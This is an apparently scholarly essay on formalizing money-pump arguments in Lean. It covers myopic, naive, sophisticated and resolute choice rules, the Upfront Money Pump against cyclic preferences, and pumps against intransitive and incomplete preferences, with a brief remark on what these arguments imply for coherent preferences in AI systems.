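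A choice rule can return a set of acceptable plans or a set of acceptable moves at each node, and these are not interchangeable. Huntley and Troffaes describe a walker who can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast and then decide whether to take a waterproof. Suppose a rule returns two plans, taking the waterproof only if the forecast is rain and taking it only if the forecast is dry. Taking it and leaving it are then both acceptable after either forecast, so a list of acceptable moves would also allow the walker to take it after both forecasts or after neither, two plans the rule did not return.

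### Four choice rules

The professor prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to both A and A⁻. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes four ways to choose.

A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A⁻ to B, so it accepts all three offers in turn and ends up with the contract it started with and less money.

A naive agent looks at the prospects of all available plans, picks one it finds acceptable and starts on it, without asking whether it will carry the plan through. It does the same at the next node. This requires a rule for choosing among more than two prospects. Gustafsson uses a rule by Schwartz, under which X is unacceptable only if some available Y is preferred both to X and to everything to which X is preferred. The more obvious rule, to choose something to which nothing else is preferred, would exclude all four contracts, because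 the professor prefers some other contract to each. Schwartz's rule excludes A⁻, because the professor prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only contract to which A⁻ is preferred. It allows A, B and C.

B is an acceptable goal at the start, so a naive professor may accept the first two offers to get it. But at the third offer only A⁻ and B are left, and the professor takes A⁻, so a naive agent can never end up with B.

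A sophisticated agent avoids the standard pump by backward induction, reasoning back from the last offer. It foresees that taking B would lead to A⁻, so it would keep C at the second offer. This effectively makes the first offer a choice between C and A, so the agent accepts and ends with C, having paid nothing.

A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and follows it, even where it would choose differently without the plan. It can refuse every offer and keep A. It can also plan to end up with B, but then it has to turn down A⁻ at the last offer, although it prefers A⁻ to B.

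| Choice rule | C for A? | B for C? | A⁻ for B? | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | accepts | accepts | accepts | A⁻ |
| Naive | either | either | accepts | A, C or A⁻ |
| Sophisticated | accepts | declines | would accept | C |
| Resolute | follows plan | follows plan | follows plan | A, B or C |

The naive and resolute rows depend on the rule for choosing among several prospects. Another of Schwartz's rules permits A⁻ from the start, so under that rule even a resolute agent could choose a plan that leads to its exploitation. A theorem about naive or resolute agents must therefore also specify which rule the agent uses to choose among prospects.

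### Assumptions behind backward induction

Sophisticated choice can be written as a short function:

```lean
def backward {Z : Type} (pref : Z → Z → Bool) (mix : ℚ → Z → Z → Z) :
    Tree Z → Option Z
  | .outcome z => some z
  | .chance p _ l r => do
      let x ← backward pref mix l
      let y ← backward pref mix r
      return mix p x y
  | .choice l r => do
      let x ← backward pref mix l
      let y ← backward pref mix r
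      if pref x y then return x
      else if pref y x then return y
      else none
```

`pref x y` means that the agent strictly prefers x to y, and `mix p x y` is the prospect of getting x with probability p and y otherwise. With the professor's preferences and `standardPump`, the result is `some C`. The function has four built-in assumptions. They should appear in a theorem's documentation or, better, as hypotheses about an arbitrary choice rule.

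**The agent knows the tree.** `backward` takes the whole tree as its input. This still allows for an agent that is unsure which offers will come, since uncertainty about a tree's structure can be represented by adding natural nodes, as Petersen points out. But the model does not cover an agent that has never thought of a later offer. If the professor heard of each offer only when the dean made it, foresight would not help and the result would be A⁻.

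The tree is also finite, which excludes some awkward cases. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each adding a little money to A, in which an agent that accepts every offer must give everything back and pay a penalty, ending with A⁻. A myopic agent with ordinary preferences accepts them all. Gustafsson replies that foresight could never require an agent to accept every offer, because accepting the first would then lead to A⁻ and the agent would do better to refuse it. In an infinite tree, however, backward induction may have no last node to start from.

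**Preferences are stable.** The same `pref` applies at every node. Gustafsson defends this assumption by noting that an agent that must give up its cyclic preferences to avoid a loss has not shown that they were rational. The exact meaning of stability can matter. Rabinowicz (2000) had to clarify it in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* to answer an objection by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

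**Decision-Tree Separability** is the condition that only what lies ahead in the tree matters to a choice. `backward` satisfies it automatically because its result for part of a tree depends only on that part. A theorem that covers resolute agents needs a more general type of choice rule that also takes the path already followed as an input.

Huntley and Troffaes study a related condition, subtree perfectness. If someone plans to refuse scones and then choose ice cream over cake, the condition requires them to choose ice cream also when the only choice is between ice cream and cake. A rule that selects whole plans by their results in each state satisfies this condition in every tree only if it ranks options completely and transitively. With cyclic preferences or preferential gaps, a naive agent therefore sometimes departs from its plan, a sophisticated agent stops choosing among all plans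 by their results, and a resolute agent gives up separability.

**The agent trusts its later rationality, even after irrational moves.** Gustafsson shows why this matters with a money pump in which the dean repeats any offer the professor refuses, up to three offers in total. Backward induction predicts that accepting C at the start will lead to A⁻ and refusing it will lead to B. The professor prefers A⁻ to B, so the professor accepts C and ends up with A⁻.

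Now suppose the professor expects to make one mistake: after accepting C and refusing B once, the professor would refuse B again, despite preferring it to C. Refusing B the first time then makes sense too, because it leads to C rather than A⁻. Since accepting C at the start now leads to C and refusing it leads to B, the professor refuses, ends up with B and avoids the pump. The predicted mistake never happens, because the professor could make it only after an earlier irrational move. It is hard to see why a rational agent would have to trust itself in situations it can reach only by being irrational. The Upfront Money Pump, covered in the next section, needs a weaker form of trust.

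### Ties and preferential gaps

`backward` returns `none` when the agent prefers neither option, even if both branches lead to the same prospect. One `none` deep in the tree can make the result for the whole tree undefined. Petersen notes that backward induction gives no result when two prospects are equally good or when the agent can't compare them.

Suppose the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can pay a dollar for the egg now, or wait and choose between the egg and the album for free. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar charge. It should wait if it expects to choose the egg later, but if it expects to choose the album, it has no reason to favour either option. We therefore can't use backward induction to recommend a first move without predicting the later choice.

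Rabinowicz's solution splits the problem into several versions, one for each move the agent might choose. In each version, the agent assumes it will make that move and reasons backward as usual. It then compares the plans that survive and picks one with the best prospect. For the egg and the album, all three plans survive the splitting, but the agent drops the plan of paying a dollar because getting the egg free is better. In Lean, the function would return a set of prospects instead of an `Option`, with a final comparison at the root.

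Splitting assumes that an agent will follow its plan as long as it has no reason to deviate. Rabinowicz also considers an agent that treats its future choice between tied options as random. The difference can matter even when the options are equal in value. Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a sum of money it considers just as good, say $650,000. It will be indifferent if it gets to choose, but beforehand it may prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $650,000. Such preferences violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two prospects with the same third prospect in the same proportions never changes their ranking.

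With splitting, this agent plans to take the ticket. If it treats the choice as random, it can't count on completing either plan and expects a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of the money. A theorem must therefore specify how the agent breaks ties, not just that it uses backward induction.

For agents with preferential gaps, splitting does not always prevent a loss. Petersen considers Richard Bradley's strong maximality, a rule that rejects any option worse than another and then any option just as good as a rejected one. He proves that this rule can lead to a dominated result even with splitting, and fixes the problem with a refined rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, discussed further in the section on complete preferences.

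Backward induction does not require completeness, so the choice rule need not rank all options. In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes describe a method that carries sets of acceptable plans backward through the tree, applying the choice rule at every node. The result agrees with a choice among all plans at once if and only if the rule has four properties.

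### The dispute over resolute choice

In any money pump, the agent can plan to refuse every offer. If it is resolute and never adopts a plan that is a soured version of another, it can't end up paying for what it could have kept for free. Money-pump arguments therefore work only if resolute choice is irrational or unavailable.

The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice. One consideration in its favour is that an agent can lose money by planning around the choices it expects to make later. Take an agent that prefers a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people have such preferences. In an example from Rabinowicz, the agent has an 11% chance of being offered a choice between the certain million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, it prefers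 the plan of taking the gamble, but it foresees that it would take the million when the time came. If it is sophisticated, it pays a small fee in advance to have the million removed from the choice. A resolute agent plans to take the gamble and sticks to the plan, so it saves the fee in every possible state.

A sophisticated agent can answer that the cheaper plan was never feasible for it, so there is nothing to regret. McClennen would reply that the plan is infeasible only because the agent ignores its past commitments. Rabinowicz says that McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both criticize sophisticated choice for being exclusively forward-looking.

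Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until somebody explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|
| It follows the plan although it prefers to deviate | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to abandon its old preferences to avoid a loss, they still seem irrational |
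| Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate | People who make a plan can still break it, and binding oneself is an extra option that the tree doesn't contain |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | Its ordinary preferences should already include everything it cares about |
| It cares whether it kept to the plan, so this is part of the outcome | Having once made a plan is no reason to follow it |
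| It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This is no help with cyclic preferences, and with gaps it isn't irrational to deviate |

Formalizing the argument shows that these proposals depart from it in different places. An agent that changes its preferences violates the assumption that `pref` is stable. An agent that binds itself faces a different tree. Gustafsson responds by adding the act of binding to the tree and making it so costly that the agent rejects it. If an agent cares about keeping its plans, the outcomes have to include its history, so A⁻ becomes several outcomes. None of these agents is a counterexample to a theorem about `backward`, because none of them satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.

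Including history in the outcomes is the hardest of these moves to exclude. If outcomes can include any fact about the tree, no sequence of choices is irrational. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle that two outcomes count as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that rationality requires indifference to whether one has been money pumped. By the third offer, the chance to keep A for free is gone, and caring about it would be like caring about a sunk cost. He acknowledges that restricting what an agent may care about departs from purely formal decision theory.

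The real disagreement is in the first row of the table. The philosopher David Gauthier defended following a plan against one's present preference because adopting and keeping the plan turns out better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant once the agent wants to deviate, because the agent now has an alternative it prefers to following the plan. The reply is convincing if one accepts separability, the principle that an agent should consider only the options still open to it. Gauthier and McClennen reject that principle, so the reply gives them little reason to change their minds.

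Writers have not always kept these assumptions apart. McClennen's *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) argues that Hammond's single principle, that acts should be valued by their consequences, brings with it several separate conditions, including separability. Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) proposes a compromise called wise choice, which combines foresight with some ability to adjust one's preferences to a chosen plan. It treats neither separability nor the reduction of a tree to a single choice among plans as a general requirement.

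For AI alignment, it matters whether a money-pump argument is meant to show what is rational or to predict behaviour. Gustafsson defends these arguments as a test of which preferences are rational, and isn't troubled if agents can avoid actual losses. People who predict that capable AI systems will have coherent preferences because incoherent ones would cost them money need the stronger claim that those losses would actually happen. Petersen points out that alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resolute choice under the name "updatelessness". A system that chose resolutely could keep cyclic preferences without ever losing money because of them, whether or not it counts as rational.

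The best formal treatment makes the choice rule an explicit parameter of the theorem. One can then prove that, in a particular tree, a sophisticated agent loses money and a resolute agent with the same preferences does not. Neither proof requires deciding whether McClennen is right that resolute choice is rational.

### Reusing verified work on sequential decisions

Users of Isabelle and Rocq have verified much of the theory of Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a numerical reward at each step. Others have verified backward induction in Idris, a programming language whose types can express theorems. These proofs typically show that backward induction, or a related algorithm, finds a plan with the highest expected total reward.

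The theorem does not apply to the professor, because rewards for the three contracts would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no numbers can. Numerical rewards also rule out preferential gaps, since of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. An agent in such a library therefore already has the complete and transitive preferences that money-pump arguments are supposed to establish.

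Verified decision processes are more useful for the converse, that an agent that maximizes expected utility can't be pumped in a finite tree. If backward induction always finds a plan with the highest expected utility, the agent never ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. Verified decision processes may also save work when a tree has chance nodes, because they already handle probabilities and policies. Huntley and Troffaes's results are a better model for the pumps themselves, since they assume neither probabilities nor numerical utilities and allow almost any choice rule. The inventory above does not cover the Isabelle, Rocq, Agda and Idris work on sequential decisions, so it is worth checking whether any of that work accepts an arbitrary preference relation before writing new definitions.

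## The money pump for transitive preferences

The professor with the three contracts avoids the Standard Money Pump by looking ahead. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) rearranged the offers so that looking ahead leads to the loss.

### The Upfront Money Pump

The professor starts with contract A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean announces up to three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

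1. Pay $20 and keep A. This is the soured contract A⁻.
2. If the professor refuses, swap A for B.
3. If the professor refuses again, swap A for C. Refusing this too leaves the professor with A.

At node 3 the professor would choose C over A, so refusing at node 2 leads to C. The professor prefers B to C and would therefore take B at node 2, so refusing at node 1 leads to B. Because the professor prefers A⁻ to B, they take A⁻ at node 1, paying the dean $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing three times.

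In the earlier pump with repeated offers, the professor could avoid exploitation by expecting to make a mistake after an irrational move. That doesn't work here, because every move that backward induction recommends ends the tree. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such trees BI-terminating. They need to assume only that the professor acts rationally, and expects to, at nodes that rational moves can reach.

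Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer, so that the professor is still rational at node 2. If it were also rational to refuse there, the professor would still be rational at node 3 and would take C. But the professor would know this at node 2 and prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 is irrational and the professor would take B. The professor knows this at node 1 and prefers A⁻ to B, so it is irrational to refuse the first offer after all. In Lean, with `d₁` and `d₂` standing for "it is rational to refuse" at nodes 1 and 2, the logic is a single line:

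```lean
example (d₁ d₂ : Prop) (node2 : d₁ → d₂ → False)
    (node1 : d₁ → ¬ d₂ → False) : ¬ d₁ :=
  fun h => node1 h (node2 h)
```

The hypotheses `node1` and `node2` contain all the claims about rational agents. The conclusion is slightly weaker than it looks, because accepting the first offer might be irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that one can consistently suppose that accepting is rational, and that it obviously is if the professor expects to end up with B by refusing.

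The same proof fails for the pump with repeated offers. One can show that refusing the first offer leads to B if refusing is rational, but a contradiction also requires showing that accepting leads to A⁻. Accepting might be irrational, and the assumptions don't settle what the professor would do after an irrational choice.

Tom Dougherty's Deluxe Money Pump avoids backward induction. The agent owns one unit each of A, B and C, and can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a small price. It prefers to accept each offer whatever it does about the others, and if it accepts all three, it ends up with its original goods and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has. The argument also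 assumes that accepting one offer doesn't affect how the agent responds to the next.

### The theorem in Lean

The following theorem uses the `Tree` type and the `backward` function from the previous section. `Souring x' x` means that x' is a souring of x, and `refuseAll` computes what the agent keeps if it refuses every offer.

```lean
def upfront {Z : Type} (a a' b c : Z) : Tree Z :=
  .choice (.outcome a')
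    (.choice (.outcome b) (.choice (.outcome c) (.outcome a)))

def refuseAll {Z : Type} : Tree Z → Option Z
  | .outcome z => some z
  | .choice _ decline => refuseAll decline
  | .chance _ _ _ _ => none

theorem cycle_pumped {Z : Type} (pref : Z → Z → Bool)
    (mix : ℚ → Z → Z → Z) (Souring : Z → Z → Prop)
    (margin : ∀ x y, pref x y →
      ∃ x', Souring x' x ∧ pref x x' ∧ pref x' y)
    (a b c : Z) (hab : pref a b) (hbc : pref b c) (hca : pref c a) :
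    ∃ (t : Tree Z) (a' : Z), refuseAll t = some a ∧ Souring a' a ∧
      pref a a' ∧ backward pref mix t = some a' := by
  obtain ⟨a', hs, haa', ha'b⟩ := margin a b hab
  exact ⟨upfront a a' b c, a', rfl, hs, haa',
    by simp [upfront, backward, hbc, hca, ha'b]⟩
```

If an agent has cyclic preferences over A, B and C, and would still hold each strict preference if the preferred option came at some small price, then there is a finite tree in which the agent can keep A by refusing every offer, but backward induction selects A⁻. The proof takes the price from `margin`, builds the tree and computes the backward-induction outcome.

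The computation uses only the preferences for C over A, B over C, and A⁻ over B. The preference for A over B is needed only to find the price. The preference for A over A⁻ isn't used in the computation, but the conclusion must include it, as `pref a a'`, for the theorem to be about exploitation. An agent with the ordinary ranking A⁻, B, C, A, from best to worst, also ends up with A⁻ in this tree, but A⁻ is its favourite outcome.

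The `refuseAll` clause is just as important. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a tree that differs from the Upfront Money Pump mainly in what the agent owns at the start. Here the agent starts with A and could reach A⁺, which is A plus some money. It prefers A⁺ to A, A to B, B to C, and C to A⁺. The same backward reasoning leads it to keep A, so it misses a benefit but pays nobody. The Lean computation is the same, with A⁺ in place of A and A in place of A⁻, so only `refuseAll` distinguishes this tree from the Upfront Money Pump.

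The tree extends to longer cycles. If an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, and prefers Xₙ to X₁, the exploiter first offers to let the agent keep X₁ for a small payment, then offers X₂, X₃, …, Xₙ in turn. The formal proof then needs induction on the length of the cycle.

### Whether a small enough price exists

The argument depends mostly on the hypothesis `margin`. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends it on the grounds that anyone who strictly prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to pay something to trade B for A.

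The post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. If the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter could hold a lottery in which the agent pays the coin only with a small probability. But a lottery needs a physical device, and the post argues that no device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities. A commenter suggests that one chance in a billion is small enough in practice. The reply is that only the agent can decide what is small enough.

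Gustafsson partly anticipates this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. For agents that care only about indivisible things, such as whole coins, he replaces the small price with a small chance of paying. The exploiter then makes money only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

The objection doesn't depend on physics, because the theorem would be false without `margin` even if the exploiter could use any probability. Suppose an agent always prefers the option with the lower expected payment, and uses its cyclic preferences over contracts only to break ties. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when all three are free, but it would take a free B over A if A had any chance of costing a cent. Backward induction never leads this agent to pay for what it could have kept for free, because at each node it takes the branch with the lower expected payment.

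This exception is real but narrow. According to the post, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three contracts. The professor, who pays $20 for a preferred contract, is not such an agent.

If an agent's preferences are stronger, it can lose much more. Suppose the agent will always pay one cent more to get A rather than B, B rather than C, or C rather than A, however much it is already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the tree backward by adding earlier offers, each costing one cent more than the one after it. In their example, the agent accepts the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. This argument needs a much stronger hypothesis than `margin`. A professor earning $5,000 a year, for example, would presumably stop caring about titles long before the price reached a million dollars.

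### Redescribing the outcomes and changing preferences

Frederic Schick pointed out that an agent might prefer A⁻ to B in general but prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". Such an agent would refuse the first offer and end up with B. The Lean theorem excludes this case by using the same `a'` in `margin` and in the tree. If outcomes included their history, the A⁻ in the tree would be a different outcome, and the theorem would need a separate hypothesis that the agent prefers that outcome to B.

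Gustafsson replies that a lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost, but this is harder to maintain here because the professor still has A when the first offer arrives. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he argues that nobody can pump the professor at nodes 2 and 3, so the professor has no reason to choose differently there and will end up with B after refusing. He concludes that the professor can't rationally keep A and should treat its loss as a cost "that will be sunk". This is less convincing than the usual argument about sunk costs, because only the professor's later choices prevent the professor from keeping A.

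Redescribing outcomes can also make the tree impossible. Suppose someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. These preferences don't form a cycle if staying home instead of visiting Rome and staying home instead of mountaineering are different outcomes. If the person also prefers mountaineering to "staying home when Rome is the only alternative", there is a cycle, but nobody can offer a choice between those two outcomes.

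`Tree Z` allows any outcome to appear anywhere, so Lean would accept the impossible tree. Gustafsson lists the possibility of the tree as a separate assumption. In this example, he argues that the person may care about cowardice but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. A choice between mountaineering and staying home without being a coward is possible, so the exploiter can offer that instead.

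In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor holds A until a trade ends the sequence. This makes stable preferences easier to assume than in the Standard Money Pump, where the professor acquires a new contract with each trade and might become attached to it.

Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences, whereas the professor has the same preferences at all three nodes.

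Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible for the professor to accept the first offer, given what would happen later. He argues that the professor's preferences are irrational, not the choice. For this he needs two premises that are not in the Lean theorem. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter how often anyone meets such a dean.

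### From acyclicity to transitivity

The theorem supports acyclicity, which forbids only cycles of strict preference. But expected utility theory needs transitivity, which means that if an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it must find X at least as good as Z.

Suppose a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar but can taste a difference of two. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two lumps and three, but prefers three to one. These preferences are acyclic but not transitive.

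To find all the cases that remain, suppose an agent finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, but doesn't find X at least as good as Z. This is where completeness enters. Without it, the agent might have a preferential gap between X and Z, which is the subject of the next section. With it, the agent must strictly prefer Z to X. Each of the other two comparisons is either a strict preference or indifference, so after relabelling there are three patterns (with ≻ for strict preference and ~ for indifference):

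| Pattern | Does the Upfront Money Pump work? |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | Yes |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A | No |
| A ≻ B ~ C ~ A | No |

The coffee drinker has the last pattern if A is three lumps, B is one and C is two. At node 3 the drinker is indifferent between C and A, so `backward` returns `none`. If we allow either choice there, refusing at node 2 leads to A or C. A is better than B and C is at least as good as B, so the drinker refuses. The drinker also refuses to pay at node 1 and gets a cup of coffee for free.

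In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a way to turn such preferences into a cycle by using lotteries. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and three gambles pay out cups with different numbers of lumps:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G₃ | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The drinker prefers the cup from G₁ to the one from G₂ on red and is indifferent between them on the other colours. A dominance principle requires preferring a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in at least one event with positive probability, so the drinker should prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, the drinker should prefer G₂ to G₃ because of green, and G₃ to G₁ because of blue. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works with gambles in place of contracts. The Lean version applies `cycle_pumped` with `Z` as a type of gambles and adds dominance as a hypothesis.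 `margin` must then hold for gambles too.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the reasoning but argues that it applies to fewer agents than Gustafsson thought. One problem is that the probabilities are the agent's own, so a drinker who is certain that the wheel won't stop on red has no reason to prefer G₁ to G₂, which breaks the cycle. Mongin calls the remaining preferences a well-behaved ordering, but this seems to be a mistake. A drinker who ignores what happens on red finds G₁ and G₂ equally good but still prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. That is the middle pattern in the table of patterns, for which Gustafsson has another pump that needs an extra assumption about how agents handle ties.

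Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences may depend on the event itself. A climber can't rank Monte Rosa (4,633 m) against either Mont Blanc (4,810 m) or Gran Paradiso (4,061 m), but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. These preferences hold only if the climber is in fair condition next year. In excellent condition all three climbs would be equally dull, and in mediocre condition equally horrendous. If the gambles depend on the climber's condition, the climber has a strict preference in only one event, so there can't be a cycle. Mongin says that using a coloured wheel instead wouldn't help, because each colour would combine states in which the climber has different preferences.

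However, the wheel does seem to work for this climber. There are nine combinations of colour and condition. The climber is indifferent in the six without fair condition and has the three strict preferences that the cycle needs in the three with it. The dominance principle applies as long as those three combinations have positive probability. The objection is stronger if the climber's preferences in different conditions point in opposite directions, because dominance then implies nothing about gambles on colour alone.

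Sourings can also produce a cycle. Suppose that whenever an agent is indifferent between two things, a small charge on one makes the agent prefer the other. If the charges are small enough, the drinker would then prefer three lumps at two cents to one free lump, one free lump to two lumps at one cent, and two lumps at one cent to three lumps at two cents.

But this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so the money pump against such gaps also works against it. The lotteries are better for a formal proof of transitivity because using them doesn't require assuming part of the conclusion.

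### Which preferences no tree can pump

The converse worth proving is that agents with acyclic preferences can always avoid being pumped. Much of this result already exists in Rocq. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, machine-checked a proof that three statements are equivalent:

- Every agent's preferences are acyclic.
- Every finite sequential game has a Nash equilibrium.
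- Every finite sequential game has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Preferences in this work can be any relation on outcomes, provided a program can decide whether it holds, so they may be cyclic or incomplete. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no agent could get an outcome it prefers by changing only its own plan. With a single agent, it is a plan leading to an outcome to which the agent prefers no other in the tree. A subgame perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium from every later node onward. So in any tree without chance nodes, an agent with acyclic preferences has a plan that it never has reason to abandon and that doesn't end in A⁻ if A was available. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such plan when it faces a single choice between all the outcomes in the cycle.

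Acyclic preferences guarantee that a safe plan exists, but simple backward induction may not find it. Le Roux gives an example with three outcomes and an agent with only one preference. If that preference is for A over A⁻ and the third outcome is B, the agent might pick B over A at the last node and then A⁻ over B at the first. The solution is to first extend the agent's preferences to a complete ranking without ties. Backward induction then finds the best outcome by that ranking, and since the ranking includes all the original preferences, the agent can't prefer any other outcome in the tree to this one. A Lean version could use Mathlib's `extend_partialOrder`, which extends any partial order to a total one.

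The coffee drinker is therefore safe in any tree whose outcomes are cups of coffee, even though their preferences are intransitive. The exploiter needs gambles to create a cycle, so a converse has to assume acyclic preferences over everything that can appear at the end of a branch. Once the tree has chance nodes, acyclicity isn't enough, because agents that violate the independence axiom can also lose money. Agents that maximize expected utility still can't be pumped.

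The definition of a pump also needs care. The post *Money pumping* states that an agent with consistent, complete and continuous preferences is immune to "strong" money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. Its proof begins by equating such a pump with a sequence of preferences, so the result is nearly true by definition and does not cover agents with foresight.

An agent can be invulnerable to money pumps without having transitive preferences. *On money pumps* (2001), a paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable. The resolute professor is a simple example, so a correct theorem that derives transitivity from invulnerability has to specify the choice rule.

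## The money pump for complete preferences

Completeness is the axiom that, given any two prospects, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The argument for transitivity assumed completeness, and Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the remaining axioms of expected utility theory assume it too. If agents may have preferential gaps, none of these arguments can use completeness as a premise.

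### Telling a gap from indifference

We can tell a gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the two options, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives an example of how a gap can arise. Someone could become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. They have no precise way of weighing pay against fulfilment, so adding $1 to the lawyer's salary doesn't make them prefer that career.

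Formally, the test is whether there are three prospects A, A⁻ and B such that the agent prefers A to A⁻ but has no strict preference between B and either of them. If the agent's preferences are transitive, this pattern proves that they are incomplete. If they were complete, the agent would be indifferent between A⁻ and B and between B and A, so by transitivity A⁻ would be at least as good as A, contradicting the preference for A. Without transitivity, an agent that is indifferent between B and each of the other two can show the same pattern, as in the example of the trips to Austin and Boston.

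The money pump does not work against preference gaps that disappear when an option is made even slightly worse. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson stipulates that these gaps count as indifference. He notes that replacing all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences with gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. A money pump can therefore show at most that agents should not have gaps that survive a small change.

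### The single-souring tree

Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between the egg and a wedding album (B). Somebody announces two offers:

1. Swap the egg for the album.
2. If the agent accepts, swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A⁻).

Ruth Chang described this kind of tree in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent has no preference between A and B, so it may accept the first offer. It also has no preference between B and A⁻, so it may accept the second. It has then paid a dollar to get back the egg it started with. But the agent may also refuse either offer, so the pump is non-forcing. It is also a poor scheme for the exploiter, who has only swapped an album for an egg if the agent stops after the first trade.

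In the single-sweetening version, an agent that gives up A chooses between B and A⁺, which is A plus a dollar. An agent that keeps A pays nothing, but it misses A⁺, which it prefers to A.

People make three different claims about such trees. Here an outcome is dominated if the agent prefers another outcome in the same tree.

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Some permitted path ends in a dominated outcome | Yes in the single-souring tree, if a step is permitted whenever the agent prefers no alternative to something it could lead to |
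| Every permitted path ends in a dominated outcome | No, because the agent may keep A or stop at B |
| Every choice rule that respects the preferences permits a dominated path | It depends on what "respects" means |

If the agent's preferences are acyclic, the second claim fails in every finite tree without chance nodes, because the tree contains an outcome that the agent ranks below no other, and the agent may take each step towards it.

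The third claim is false if a rule counts as respecting preferences as long as it never picks an option when the agent prefers another available one. As the previous section explained, an agent can avoid dominated outcomes by reasoning backward with a complete ranking that extends its preferences. But such an agent acts as if its preferences were complete.

The claim becomes true if the rule also has to leave gaps open. The proof needs another tree, because in the single-souring tree the agent can simply keep A. In the Dual-Souring Money Pump, the first move leads either to a choice between A⁻ and B or to a choice between A and B⁻:

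```lean
theorem dual_souring {Z : Type*} (P ok : Z → Z → Prop)
    (free : ∀ x y, ¬ P y x → ok x y)
    (a a' b b' : Z) (ha : P a a') (hb : P b b')
    (h₁ : ¬ P b a') (h₂ : ¬ P a b')
    (left right : Prop) (move : left ∨ right) :
    (left ∧ ok a' b ∧ P a a') ∨ (right ∧ ok b' a ∧ P b b') :=
  move.imp (fun h => ⟨h, free a' b h₁, ha⟩)
    (fun h => ⟨h, free b' a h₂, hb⟩)
```

`P x y` means that the agent prefers x to y, and `ok x y` means that it may take x when y is the only alternative. `left` and `right` mean that the rule permits that first move, and `move` means that it permits at least one of them. Whichever first move the agent makes, it may end up with a soured version of something it could have had by making the other. The theorem implicitly assumes Decision-Tree Separability, because `ok` takes only the two remaining options as arguments, not the path already followed. A rule can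 avoid the result by closing some preference gaps or by taking that path into account.

### Thornley's policy

Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to that option. In the single-souring tree, an agent that has given up A therefore refuses A⁻ and keeps B, although it doesn't prefer B to A⁻.

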